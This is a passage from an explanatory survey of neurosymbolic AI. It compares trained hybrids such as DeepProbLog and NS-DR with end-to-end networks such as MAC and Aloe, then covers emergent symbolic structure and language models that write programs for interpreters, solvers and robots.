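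For larger programs, DeepProbLog automates this calculation. It collects the parts of the program that bear on the question and rewrites them as one logical formula. The possibilities in this formula can overlap. Manhaeve and colleagues give the example of a house alarm that either a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) can set off. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.3, but this counts the cases with both events twice, and the correct figure is 0.28. DeepProbLog therefore compiles the formula into a form in which alternatives never overlap, so simple additions and multiplications give the exact probability. This compilation can take a great deal of computation for large problems.

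The system also tracks the derivatives of each number in the calculation. When it adds two numbers, it adds their derivatives, and when it multiplies them, it applies the product rule. The calculation therefore produces both the final probability and its derivatives. The logic passes the derivatives for the ten digit probabilities to the network, and the usual training algorithm uses them to compute the changes to the weights. This works without giving the logic access to the network's weights or the network access to the rules.

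The program can contain unknown probabilities. In one experiment, a player tosses a coin and draws a ball from each of two urns. The player wins if the balls match in color, or if the coin lands heads and at least one ball is red. The system received only the coin images, the balls' color values and the results of 256 games. From these it learned to recognize heads and name the colors, and it estimated the coin's bias and the mix of balls in each urn. It then correctly predicted the results of all 64 test games.

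Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, compare DeepProbLog with two other frameworks that change parts of this method. Scallop can reduce computation by keeping only the most probable explanations of an answer. If it kept just one in the example above, it would use 3 with 4 and ignore 5 with 2. DomiKnowS treats the rule as a constraint on the network's outputs and lets designers add any labels they have for intermediate concepts. For example, designers could train the network on a few labeled digits as well as the sums.

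### Training through a step that has no slope

If the objection that a symbolic layer must be smooth were right, trained hybrids would have to use smooth approximations of logic and arithmetic, and would lose the exactness that was their main attraction.

DeepProbLog can be trained without taking the derivative of addition itself. The addition rule only determines which pairs of digits count towards a sum of 7. The probability of 0.62 is a sum of products of the network's outputs, so it changes smoothly with them even though the rule is discrete. Marra and colleagues make the same point about DPNL, a recent algorithm that finds the probability of an answer by searching through possible symbols.

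EM-NeSy, another method from 2026, computes how probable each symbol is given the known answer and uses these probabilities as training targets for the network. In the example, the targets for the first image would be 0.90 for "3" and 0.10 for "5". The gradient then passes only through the network. If the inference is exact, the update is the same as DeepProbLog's. EM-NeSy can use any inference engine, but an approximate one will change what the network learns.

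Abductive learning uses definite symbols instead of probabilities. Suppose the network reads two digit images as 3 and 2, but their sum is labeled 7. The logic engine treats some of the readings as unknown and looks for values that add up to 7. It can keep the 3 and change the 2 to a 4, or keep the 2 and change the 3 to a 5. The system chooses one of these revisions to train the network on, so a wrong choice gives the network a wrong label.

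The last family of methods treats the solver as a black box and estimates a slope by running the solver more than once. Suppose a network estimates the travel time for each stretch of road on a map, and a solver uses those estimates to find the fastest route. The label is the route a good driver took. A tiny change in one estimate usually leaves the solver's route the same, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere.

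The training algorithm can instead make larger changes to the estimated times. It raises them on roads the solver wrongly used, lowers them on roads it wrongly avoided, and runs the solver again. If the new route differs from the old one, the difference shows which estimates to raise and which to lower. Marra and colleagues describe a related method, I-MLE, which repeatedly perturbs the network's scores, solves the problem each time, and learns from the differences between the solutions.

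These methods answer the objection in principle, but some give the network better feedback than others. Exact probabilities take every explanation of the answer into account. Rewards, single guesses and repeated solver calls use less information, so the network may need more examples.

### Learning the concepts first

Designers can also avoid the problem by not training through the symbolic layer. Tiwari, Finzel and Schwalbe (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning*, argue that jointly trained systems such as DeepProbLog are notoriously hard to train on complex images with few labels, because gradient descent must search a vast number of possible symbol combinations. They train the vision network first and freeze it before any reasoning begins, so the network and the reasoner are not trained together.

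The network learns mostly without labels, by encoding each image in up to ten slots, ideally with one object per slot, and reconstructing the image from them. A small set of labeled images ties parts of each slot to shape, color, size and material. After training, the system picks the most probable value for each part and records it as a fact, such as "object 1 is red". A separate program then searches for a rule that distinguishes one group of images from another.

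When trained with labels for 1 percent of 70,000 CLEVR images, the network got size right 88 percent of the time and shape 71 percent, but color only 22 percent. That was enough for Popper, a program that searches for logical rules, to discover the rule "contains a yellow sphere". Popper needed a network trained with about 25 percent of the labels to find "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", and 75 percent to find "a blue sphere in front of a yellow cube".

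Separating the network from the reasoner lets designers change the reasoner without retraining the network. Tiwari and colleagues tested several reasoners on the output of one network trained with 15 percent of the labels. One reasoner, Popper, perfectly recovered the rule "a blue sphere and a yellow cube", although the network misjudged about a fifth of the colors. Popper failed completely on "exactly two metal objects", even with error-free facts. A decision tree, which sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, solved this counting rule perfectly with error-free facts but scored 0.57 out of 1 with the network's facts.

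A reasoner trained separately from the network can't correct the network's errors. In a test on photographs of skin lesions, the rule "melanoma on the back" required both the diagnosis and the body part. Two of the reasoners learned the rule almost perfectly from true labels, but they scored close to zero with facts from most of the networks, largely because the networks were poor at recognizing the body part. These errors stayed in the facts, whereas DeepProbLog uses a wrong sum to correct its digit reader. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that future systems could train the two stages in parallel or in alternation.

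## The case for one network trained end to end, and how it displaced the hybrids

Every hybrid described so far depends on rules or operations that people wrote for it. Most also need extra labels, a pretrained detector or carefully ordered training. Supporters of end-to-end networks believe this effort gives only a temporary advantage. Around 2020, results began to support their view on several tests that had exposed the weaknesses of ordinary networks.

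### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of this view. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and argues that general methods able to use more computing power have far outperformed methods built on human knowledge of the subject.

He attributes this to the falling price of computing. Researchers tend to plan as if they will always have the same amount of it, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But if the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much computing after ten years, while a hand-written rule does not improve.

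Sutton's examples come from games, speech and vision. In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search or learning.

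Sutton thinks that relying on human knowledge and relying on computing power conflict in practice, though they need not. He reasons that time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and that built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale. He advises designers to build in only the methods for discovering structure and to leave out ideas such as space, objects and symmetries.

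He held to this position in 2025, saying in a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, had a different objection, that neurosymbolic approaches are "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. Trained hybrids already have methods for getting around this problem, although some of these methods give the network poorer feedback.

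The usual reply to Sutton is that his own evidence includes symbolic methods. He names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing power, and a chess program searches a tree of legal moves generated from explicit rules. Scientific American points out that Stockfish, the best chess program today, still pairs a neural network with such a tree. This is consistent with Sutton's essay, which recommends search, but it contradicts any general rule against symbolic elements.

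His examples count against encoding how experts think about chess, but not against encoding the rules of chess, which are short, exact and complete. The rule for adding two digits is like the rules of chess, whereas Cyc's rule that parents love their children is more like advice on how to play well.

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members whether neural networks alone would match or surpass human intelligence, and the vast majority said no.

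### Catching up on still images

The first results on CLEVR, the collection of generated pictures and multi-step questions, seemed to show that a network needs built-in reasoning steps. A standard network that combined an image reader with a question reader answered 52.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 46.8 percent for a network given only the questions.

Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, overturned that impression with a general-purpose design. An image network computes many feature maps, which are grids of numbers showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place in the picture. In FiLM, a second network reads the question and outputs two numbers for each map, a scale γ and a shift β. These change every value in the map:

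new value = γ × old value + β

Suppose one map has the value 0.9 where there is a cube and 0.2 elsewhere. If γ is 3 and β is −1, these values become 1.7 and −0.4. The network then sets negative values to zero, so only the cube is left. Another question might produce a γ and β of 0, which would switch the map off. In this way the question controls how the network processes the image, although nobody has defined an operation such as Filter or Count. (Real feature maps seldom correspond to a single word as neatly as this one does.)

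FiLM answered 97.7 percent of the questions correctly after training only on images, questions and answers. A successor to the module networks needed 700,000 labeled programs to reach 96.9 percent, and with 9,000 it reached only 88.6 percent.

*Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning* (Hudson and Manning, 2018) then raised the score to 98.9 percent with a network called MAC. MAC has more structure than FiLM but still uses no program. It is a chain of identical cells, 12 in the best version. Each cell puts weights on the words of the question, uses the result to put weights on regions of the image, and combines what it finds there with a memory from the previous cell. The weights change smoothly, so gradient descent can train the whole chain at once.

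In one example, the question identifies a purple cylinder only by its position relative to other objects. The first cell puts most of its weight on a tiny blue block, the next on the sphere in front of that block, and the third on the cylinder. A symbolic program would take similar steps, but the network learned them from answers alone.

The hybrids matched or beat these networks on accuracy. *Learning Dynamics of Attention* (Kim and Lee, 2019) lists MAC and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner at 98.9 percent, and NS-VQA, which had labels for both programs and objects, at 99.8 percent. MAC's advantage was that it needed neither those labels nor an object detector, although it did use image features from a network pretrained on photographs. However, it was harder to inspect. Kim and Lee note that extra reasoning steps left MAC's accuracy unchanged but made its attention maps uninterpretable.

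### A harder test with colliding objects

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) moved the test from pictures to videos. It contains 20,000 five-second videos of objects colliding on a tabletop, generated with a physics simulator, and more than 300,000 questions about them. Descriptive questions ask what happened, explanatory questions ask what caused it, predictive questions ask what will happen next, and counterfactual questions ask what would happen if, say, the cylinder were not there. A counterfactual question has up to four options, and a model gets credit only if it judges every option correctly, so random guessing succeeds about 10 percent of the time.

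Ordinary networks failed again on this test. A version of MAC adapted to video answered 85.6 percent of the descriptive questions but only 13.7 percent of the counterfactual ones. When Yi and colleagues also gave it the outlines and attributes of the objects, its counterfactual score rose to 25.1 percent. They concluded that causal questions require a representation of separate objects and a model of how they move.

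NS-DR is a hybrid system that answers questions about videos. One network finds the objects in each frame, and another predicts their motion, including how they would move after the video ends or if one of them were removed. A third network turns the question into a program, and hand-written Python functions run the program on the predicted events. NS-DR reached 42.2 percent on counterfactual questions. DCL, the system in *Grounding Physical Concepts of Objects and Events Through Dynamic Visual Reasoning* (2021), trains its concepts through the symbolic program, much as the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner does. It reached 46.5 percent on the same questions.

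### How Aloe works

*Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (David Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) then described Aloe, an end-to-end network that beat both hybrids. Aloe has no question parser, separate model of motion or executor.

Aloe starts by dividing each frame into objects. A network called MONet assigns the pixels to eight slots and summarizes each slot as a vector of 16 numbers. A video sampled at 25 frames therefore becomes 200 vectors, some for empty slots. Like Tiwari and colleagues' vision network, MONet learns by reconstructing the image, but it uses no labels.

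A transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, receives these vectors along with one for each word of the question and an extra one for collecting the answer. Each layer updates every vector through attention. It scores how relevant all the other vectors are to that vector, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and adds a weighted mixture of the other vectors' contents. After 28 layers, a small network computes the answer from the extra vector.

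Attention works across the whole video, so the transformer can relate an object in one frame directly to any object in any other frame. This also helps with a flaw in MONet, which may put the green cube in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next, because the trained transformer can still follow the cube when its slot changes.

The last ingredient is masked prediction. During training, the system blanks out one object vector in each frame, and the transformer has to fill it in from everything else. If the missing vector began with 0.9 and 0.2 and the transformer produced 0.7 and 0.3, those two numbers would add 0.2² + 0.1², or 0.05, to the error. Training minimizes a combined loss:

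total loss = error on the answers + λ × error on the hidden objects

Here λ is the weight given to predicting the hidden objects, and it is 0.01 for CLEVRER. To fill in a missing object accurately, the transformer has to learn something about how objects move, and this part of the training requires no answers. Hiding one object per frame worked best, although Ding and colleagues had expected better results from hiding longer stretches of video, which would make the transformer predict further ahead.

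### What Aloe achieved

The table gives the percentage of CLEVRER questions that each system answered correctly, and the labels it used besides the answers.

| System | Extra labels | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC with object information | Objects | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR (hybrid) | Objects and programs | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
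| DCL (hybrid) | Programs | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe | None | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |

The counterfactual score overstates how well Aloe reasons about events that never happened. Ding and colleagues found that about 47 percent of the counterfactual questions involve removing an object that never hit anything, so its removal changes nothing. About 45 percent of the rest can be answered correctly by reporting what happened in the actual video. That leaves roughly 29 percent of the questions as real tests of counterfactual reasoning. Aloe scored 59.8 percent on those, which is still far above chance. Ding and colleagues did not test the hybrids separately on these questions, so the size of Aloe's lead there is unknown.

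Aloe also did well on ACRE, a test of causal inference. Each problem shows six pictures of objects on a machine that lights up if at least one of the objects is of a special kind. The system must then predict whether a new combination would light the machine, or answer "undetermined". If the machine lights up for A and B together and for B alone, B explains both results, so whether A would light it by itself is undetermined.

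On the version of ACRE where training and test problems differ in how often the machine lights up, Aloe scored 94 percent and NS-OPT, the best neurosymbolic system, scored 67 percent. Most of the gap came from cases like A and B, where Aloe scored 94 percent and NS-OPT scored 16 percent. NS-OPT was better at combining indirect evidence from several pictures, scoring 88 percent to Aloe's 71 percent. Even so, a network that learned from answers alone beat a system with causal reasoning built in, and Ding and colleagues had not tuned Aloe for the task.

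### Why hybrids lost favor

A hybrid soon retook the lead on counterfactual questions, so accuracy alone does not explain the hybrids' decline. That hybrid, VRDP, contains a physics engine and was introduced in *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (Mingyu Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2021). VRDP adjusts its estimates of each object's speed, mass and bounciness until the simulated paths match the video. It then reruns the simulation without the object the question asks about, and a program reads the collisions from the result.

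The best version of VRDP answered 84.3 percent of the counterfactual questions correctly, although Aloe still did better on descriptive and explanatory ones. VRDP's built-in knowledge suited this test unusually well, since a physics engine had also generated the videos. But it also answered 80.6 percent of questions about recordings of real billiards games correctly, compared with 72.2 percent for the best neural predictor. *Think before You Simulate* (2025) reported the best results on all four types of CLEVRER question by adding symbolic causal reasoning to neural simulators.

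A bigger problem was that people had to rebuild hybrids for each new task. David Ding and colleagues give the example of moving NS-DR from CLEVRER to CATER, a test that asks where an object ended up after other objects may have covered it and moved. Engineers would have to replace the rules for collisions and removed objects with rules for hidden objects and positions on a grid, then change the vision network to supply the facts the new rules needed.

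Aloe needed retraining for CATER, along with a new output layer and different settings, such as 16 transformer layers instead of 28, but nobody had to write new logic. With a fixed camera, it found the object 74.0 percent of the time, about as often as a specialized tracking network trained on labeled positions for every object.

The need for labels was another drawback. NS-DR learned from only 4,000 frames with labeled objects and 1,000 questions with labeled programs. These labels were easy to get for CLEVRER because the software that generates its videos and questions also records every object and program. Real videos come with no such record, and Yi and colleagues acknowledged that such labels are hard to get in real applications.

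Hybrids were also hard to train. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner failed without its curriculum, and Hudson and Manning complained that module networks relied on brittle hand-written parsers and complicated multi-stage reinforcement learning. FiLM and MAC needed only ordinary gradient descent on questions and answers.

Some symbolic layers also gained little from better hardware. *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021), which measures the computing demands of such systems, describes NS-DR's executor as a single-threaded program that runs only on an ordinary processor. The executor therefore didn't benefit from the graphics chips that made neural networks faster every year. Sutton had warned about this kind of obstacle to scaling.

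These drawbacks were hard to justify once a general network could match or beat most hybrids without them. Academic papers on neurosymbolic AI still rose sharply from about 2021, according to a count described in Scientific American, but the term also covers systems that combine networks with symbols in other ways, such as language models that write code. Some recent systems return to explicit simulation, with a general model in place of specially trained parts. *PhysMind* (2026), for example, uses Gemini-3-Flash to rebuild a CLEVRER video as an executable world, with no training for the task.

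### The structure that Aloe kept

Aloe's success is weaker evidence for networks without structure than it first appears. Ding and colleagues removed or replaced one part of Aloe at a time and measured the effect on counterfactual questions:

| Version of Aloe | Counterfactual accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.6 |
| No masked prediction | 68.7 |
| Attention within each frame, then between whole frames | 55.1 |
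| Ordinary image features instead of object vectors | 32.4 |
| Ordinary network layers instead of attention | 9.9 |

Without object vectors, Aloe would have scored below both hybrids. Yi and colleagues were therefore right that a system for these questions needs to represent separate objects. They had also called for an explicit model of motion, which turned out to be unnecessary. The version of Aloe without attention did no better than guessing, even though it had more weights than the full model.

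Sutton lists objects among the things that designers should not build in. Aloe is a compromise, because its designers chose to divide each frame into a fixed number of slots but left MONet to learn which pixels belong together. Ding and colleagues call this a "soft" bias, in contrast to the hand-written rules of the hybrids.

Later results suggest that even this much structure becomes unnecessary with enough general training. *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026) trained small vision-language models, with two or three billion weights and no object slots, on CLEVRER. One that answered directly got 90.6 percent of the items right, counting each answer option separately, which is more lenient than the scoring in the tables above. Scored the same way, Aloe, which was designed for this kind of problem, got 91.4 percent on counterfactual questions and 93.5 percent on predictive ones. The general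 model came close, though the comparison is rough because the two models' scores come from different mixes of questions.

### Symbols inside the networks

A network with no symbolic layer may still develop something like symbols. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for them in the vectors that networks compute as they process lists, sentences or code.

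If a network represents a sentence by adding up one vector per word, it loses the word order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" come out the same. A tensor product representation avoids this by tying each word to its position. For each word, it multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the position's vector, which gives a grid, and then it adds up the grids.

For example, let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and let the subject position be (1, 0) and the object position (0, 1). Simple addition of the two nouns gives (4, 3) in either order. With the tensor product, and leaving out the verb, the two sentences get different grids:

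| Sentence | Subject column | Object column |
|---|---|---|
| Cats chase dogs | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Dogs chase cats | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

In a real network, the columns would be stretched, rotated and mixed together, so nobody could read them off directly. McCoy and colleagues' method, DISCOVER, allows for this. Its formula for the network's vector is:

vector = W(sum of word ⊗ position) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for the multiplication just described, and W and b do the stretching, rotating and shifting. DISCOVER learns W, b and the vectors for words and positions so that the formula's vectors match the network's as closely as possible. The researchers then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and check whether the network still gives the right answers.

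It usually does. The researchers found this kind of structure in seven language models that were processing lists and sentences. They tested one of these, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and English grammar. When they replaced the model's own vectors with the formula's, its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task. The formula worked much less well when they gave every word the same position, which shows that it isn't so flexible that it would fit anything.

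McCoy and colleagues also edited single parts of the structure. When GPT-OSS was working on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the part of its vectors that stood for the 3 and added the part for an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this type worked about 98 percent of the time. In a sentence about economists stopping polite tourists, they could make "polite" describe the economists instead. Across 31 types of edit, the model responded as intended about 90 percent of the time, so it relies on this structure to compute its answers.

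Both sides can cite this result. Supporters of symbols can argue that symbolic structure must be important for these tasks if networks develop it even when designers don't build it in. The result also fits Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system, because the analysis found something close to one. Supporters of end-to-end training can answer that designers don't need to build in the structure, since ordinary training produced it.

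McCoy and colleagues take a middle position, that networks approximate symbol systems without fully becoming them. Their evidence includes the failed edits and a test in which a second network reconstructed complex sentences, each from the vector for its final period. It got 71 percent of sentences exactly right from GPT-OSS's own vectors, but 96 percent from the formula's cleaner versions. They suggest that the deviations from the formula may help networks handle the parts of language that don't follow strict rules.

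The result does not make these networks neurosymbolic in the usual sense, since no program manipulates their internal structures exactly. It also does not show how the networks create these structures, or whether the structures would appear without training data written by people who already use symbols. A network that has them may still fail on new combinations. Earlier researchers found that networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may build these structures only for combinations it has met in training.

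## The case for language models that write the program

A neural network that handles symbols only approximately can still write exact ones for a separate program to execute. Code-writing models work this way, and they avoid much of the labor that discouraged researchers from using trained hybrids. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner needed its own small language and parser for pictures of simple objects, and neither would help with controlling a robot or preparing a tax return. A language model that has learned Python from public code can write programs for all of these tasks, and the standard Python interpreter can run them.

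### A language that nobody had to design

The early systems, from 2022 and 2023, relied on few-shot prompting. The prompt contains a few example requests, each with a suitable program, and then a new request. The model continues the pattern by writing a program for the new request, and its weights don't change. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) wrote programs by hand for 31 questions about photographs and drew the examples in their prompts from that set, which was far smaller than what the module networks had needed.

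The method works only if the model can program well. Chen, Ma and colleagues tested several models on school math problems in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022). Codex, an OpenAI model trained on large amounts of code, solved 71.6 percent of them. (OpenAI's current coding agent has the same name.) CodeGen, an open model with 16 billion weights, solved at most 12.7 percent, perhaps because it was too small and had too little training.

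### From a word problem to Python

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the method with a word problem about a bakery. The bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and then gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store. The task is to find how many loaves it has left. In the example, a language model that reasons in words correctly adds up the 132 loaves sold, but then subtracts the 6 returned loaves instead of adding them, and gets 62.

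With PAL, the model writes a program instead, such as this one:

```
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
print(baked - sold + returned)
```

The interpreter correctly prints 74. But using Python does not prevent the mistake in the worded answer. If the model had put a minus sign before `returned`, the interpreter would have printed 62. The model still has to understand the story, because the interpreter only does the calculation.

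Language models were poor at calculation in 2022. Gao and colleagues made a set of school problems harder by replacing one number in each with a random number of up to seven digits. They examined 25 answers that the model had reasoned out in words, and in 16 the reasoning was nearly the same as for the original problem, so the model had mostly failed at the arithmetic. The model solved 61.2 percent of the harder problems when it wrote programs and 23.1 percent when it reasoned in words.

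Meaningful variable names also help the model keep track of what each number stands for, although Python would run the bakery program equally well with `a`, `b` and `c`.

Chen and colleagues independently developed nearly the same method and gave further reasons for it. If a model gets each addition right 90 percent of the time, it has less than a 1 percent chance of getting 50 in a row right, whereas a Python loop can repeat a step 50 times without error. Python also has libraries for harder mathematics. To find an unknown interest rate, the model can write the equation and have SymPy, an algebra library, solve it.

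Some problems need the model again after the program has run. In one example, a program calculates that two trains will meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m., and the model converts this to a clock time, 1:03 p.m. Without examples to follow, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments, which Python ignores, instead of as code. Chen and colleagues made this less likely by lowering the probability of the # sign that begins a comment.

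### Programs that call vision models

VisProg, Gupta and Kembhavi's system, extends the method to images. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, writes its programs from a set of 20 modules, some of which are pretrained vision networks. To hide an actor's face in a photograph, for example, the program finds all the faces, selects the one that matches the actor's name, and covers it with an emoji. VisProg has its own simple language and an interpreter that runs one line at a time and stores each result for later lines to use.

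Surís, Menon and Vondrick (2023), in *ViperGPT*, use ordinary Python instead. Their prompt describes a set of functions, such as `find` for locating objects and `compute_depth` for estimating distance, much as a manual would for a human programmer. One of their examples is a picture of two children and some muffins, with the question of how many muffins each child can have for it to be fair. In simplified form, the program is:

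```
muffins = image.find("muffin")
children = image.find("kid")
print(len(muffins) // len(children))
```

The first line calls an object detector, which returns eight pieces of the image with a muffin in each. The second returns two pieces with a child in each. The last line counts both lists and divides 8 by 2, so the answer is 4. Codex takes only text, so it inferred that "fair" means an equal share from the question alone, without the picture.

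A person can check every step of this calculation. If the detector missed a muffin, the program would divide 7 by 2, round down and answer 3, without reporting an error. But anyone who looked at the list of muffins would find the mistake.

The earlier module networks had to learn even logical steps such as comparing two values, and Surís and colleagues point out that the modules often didn't learn what their designers intended. ViperGPT uses Python for comparison and division and pretrained networks for vision, so nothing needs further training.

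The program can also query a language model for everyday knowledge. To find a drink without alcohol, it uses a vision model to identify each drink and then queries GPT-3 about whether that drink contains alcohol. Cyc's engineers would have had to write down such facts themselves. GPT-3 removes that work, but its answers may be wrong.

ViperGPT beat other systems that had no training for the task, but it did much worse than trained networks. On GQA, a set of questions about real photographs, it scored 48.1 percent, while the best trained network in the comparison scored 72.1 percent.

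### Programs for robots and solvers

A program can also control a robot. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) give the example of asking a robot to move a Coke can a bit to the right. Earlier language-model planners could break this request into steps, but they needed a ready-made skill for "move a bit right". Codex, a language model, writes code that closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and releases the can there. It can also write loops that respond to what the camera sees, such as moving right until an apple comes into view. When someone asks the robot to do this again but faster, the model doubles the speed in the code.

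The model can call functions that don't exist yet. For "stack the blocks in the empty bowl", it might write a short program that calls `stack_objs_in_order`. The system detects that this function is undefined and prompts the model to write it. If the new function calls another missing one, the system repeats the process. Before running any code, the system also checks for a few risky commands, such as those that import other software.

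Logic puzzles require a different kind of program. People often solve them by trying a possibility, following its consequences and ruling it out, which is hard to write as a fixed list of steps. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, therefore have the language model describe the puzzle and leave the search to a solver. Suppose a shelf holds three books, the red one is on the far left, and the blue one is to the right of the yellow one. The model would write something like this:

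```
red, yellow and blue are each 1, 2 or 3
red, yellow and blue are all different
red = 1
blue > yellow
```

The solver finds the only solution, which is red 1, yellow 2 and blue 3. The language model then turns this into an answer in words. Logic-LM has four solvers for different kinds of problem, including Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft.

Having the model write the formal description addresses the obstacle Szeider and Freuder saw in constraint programming, which is that most people can't state their problems formally. If an error in the description stops the solver, the system sends the error message back to the model, which corrects the description and tries again. But the solver can't detect a valid description that misstates the problem. If the model wrote "blue < yellow" by mistake, the solver would put the books in the wrong order and report no error. So Pan and colleagues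 guarantee sound reasoning only if the model has stated the problem correctly.

### The coding agent's loop

PAL ran each program once, after the model had finished writing it. A coding agent runs its code as it works and reads the results, which Logic-LM did only with error messages. Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a year of expenses in a spreadsheet. It might proceed like this:

1. The agent writes a program that adds up the "amount" column, and runs it.
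2. Python stops with an error, because it can't convert the text "1,200" into a number.
3. The agent reads the error, adds a line that removes commas, and runs the program again. The answer is 48,310.
4. To check this, the agent prints the last few rows. The final row is a total that someone typed in, so the program has counted everything twice.
5. The agent leaves out that row and gets 24,155.

The error message showed the problem with the commas, but it took a further check to find the double counting. An agent that stopped after the third step would have reported the wrong total with no sign that it was wrong.

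The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner's parser also learned from running its programs, but its only feedback was whether the answer was right. A coding agent gets an error message that identifies the faulty line, and it can fix that line at once, without any change to its weights. Developers can also train the underlying model on the results of running code, as they have for several recent visual systems.

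*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why code suits this loop. The agent can run code to find out what its plan does. It can also inspect the intermediate results, as in the fourth step above. Finally, code and files persist, so the agent can return to them later in a long task. These properties let agents write their own tests, temporary tools and reusable procedures.

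The loop has its own weaknesses. Chiatti and colleagues warn that language models are often unreliable at choosing tools and combining the results of several calls. In a long task, an early poor choice or misread result can ruin all the later steps.

### Visual systems that write their own tools

VisProg and ViperGPT could use only the functions their designers had supplied. As *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) points out, VisProg needs a new module for each new type of question. Someone still has to extend the system by hand, which is a milder form of the problem hybrids had.

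*PyVision* (2025) describes a system that writes its own image tools as it needs them. In one example, the user asks about an advertising board in a photograph. The model writes code to crop the image, looks at the result, and adjusts the coordinates over three rounds until it has isolated the board. For a spot-the-difference puzzle, it subtracts one picture's pixel values from the other's, leaving only the differences. Unlike Codex in ViperGPT, the model sees the images and can change its approach after each step.

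In practice, many of these tools are very simple. *PyVision-RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train open models to work this way. When its video model answered questions about space and distance, 87.4 percent of its tool calls just fetched and displayed frames from the video. The image model often wrote code that redisplayed the original picture unchanged. So a model that is free to write any tool may still do little of its reasoning in code.

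Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond NL2Code*, distinguish two kinds of system. In one, the program's output is the answer, as in ViperGPT's muffin example. In the other, the program produces a new view of the image, such as an enlarged detail, and the model reads the answer from that. The program does the reasoning in the first kind, but the network does most of it in the second.

Several systems from 2026 give the program more of the work. *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning* (2026) supplies no tools. The model has to write the whole procedure for analyzing the image, and the program's output is the final answer. *VisualCoding* (2026) has the model write one program for a whole family of tasks and improve it using labeled examples. The system then freezes the program and reuses it for new images. *Vis2State* (2026) has the model record what it sees in an explicit state, and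 code then computes from that state. If the model notices a mistake in the state, it can correct it and run the code again.

A model can also write code that adds to an image. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, train models to draw extra lines on geometry diagrams by writing SVG, a text format for line drawings. The system renders the drawing and returns it to the model, which continues reasoning with the added lines visible.

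Some systems that write programs still use supplied tools. The coding agents in *Vision-as-a-Tool* (2026) receive a target image and write code to reproduce it as a web page, drawing or 3D scene. They render each draft and revise it. At every step, an agent can write code, use its own vision if it has any, or call a specialized visual tool. These tools let even a text-only model do the task.

### Rules that change a model's probabilities

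The programs described so far produce either an answer or something for the model to read. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses programs to change a language model's probabilities directly. Its system, NeSyS, is a world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, such as which page will appear after a click in a simulated online store.

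The language model gives each candidate outcome *i* a probability *p*. A set of Python rules then scores the same candidates. A rule usually returns 0, because it doesn't apply, but otherwise it returns a positive number for a plausible outcome and a negative number for an implausible one. NeSyS multiplies each rule's score by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a total, *E*. The new score for the candidate is:

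new score = p × exp(γE)

Here γ controls how much influence the rules have. It equals 1 plus the difference between the largest and smallest values of ln *p* among the candidates.

Suppose a shopper enters a search, and the language model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a results page and 0.98 to a product page. One rule is that a search leads to a results page, so *E* is 1 for the results page and −1 for the product page. The logarithms of the two probabilities differ by about 3.9, so γ is about 4.9. The new scores are about 2.7 for the results page and 0.007 for the product page, so NeSyS correctly predicts the results page.

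If γ were always 1, the scores would be about 0.05 and 0.36, and the language model's mistake would go uncorrected. With the adjustable γ, any candidate that leads another by a full point in *E* gets the higher score, whatever probabilities the language model assigns to the two. In tests with a small Llama model, accuracy across three simulated environments averaged 82.7 percent with the adjustable γ and 70.1 percent with γ fixed at 1.

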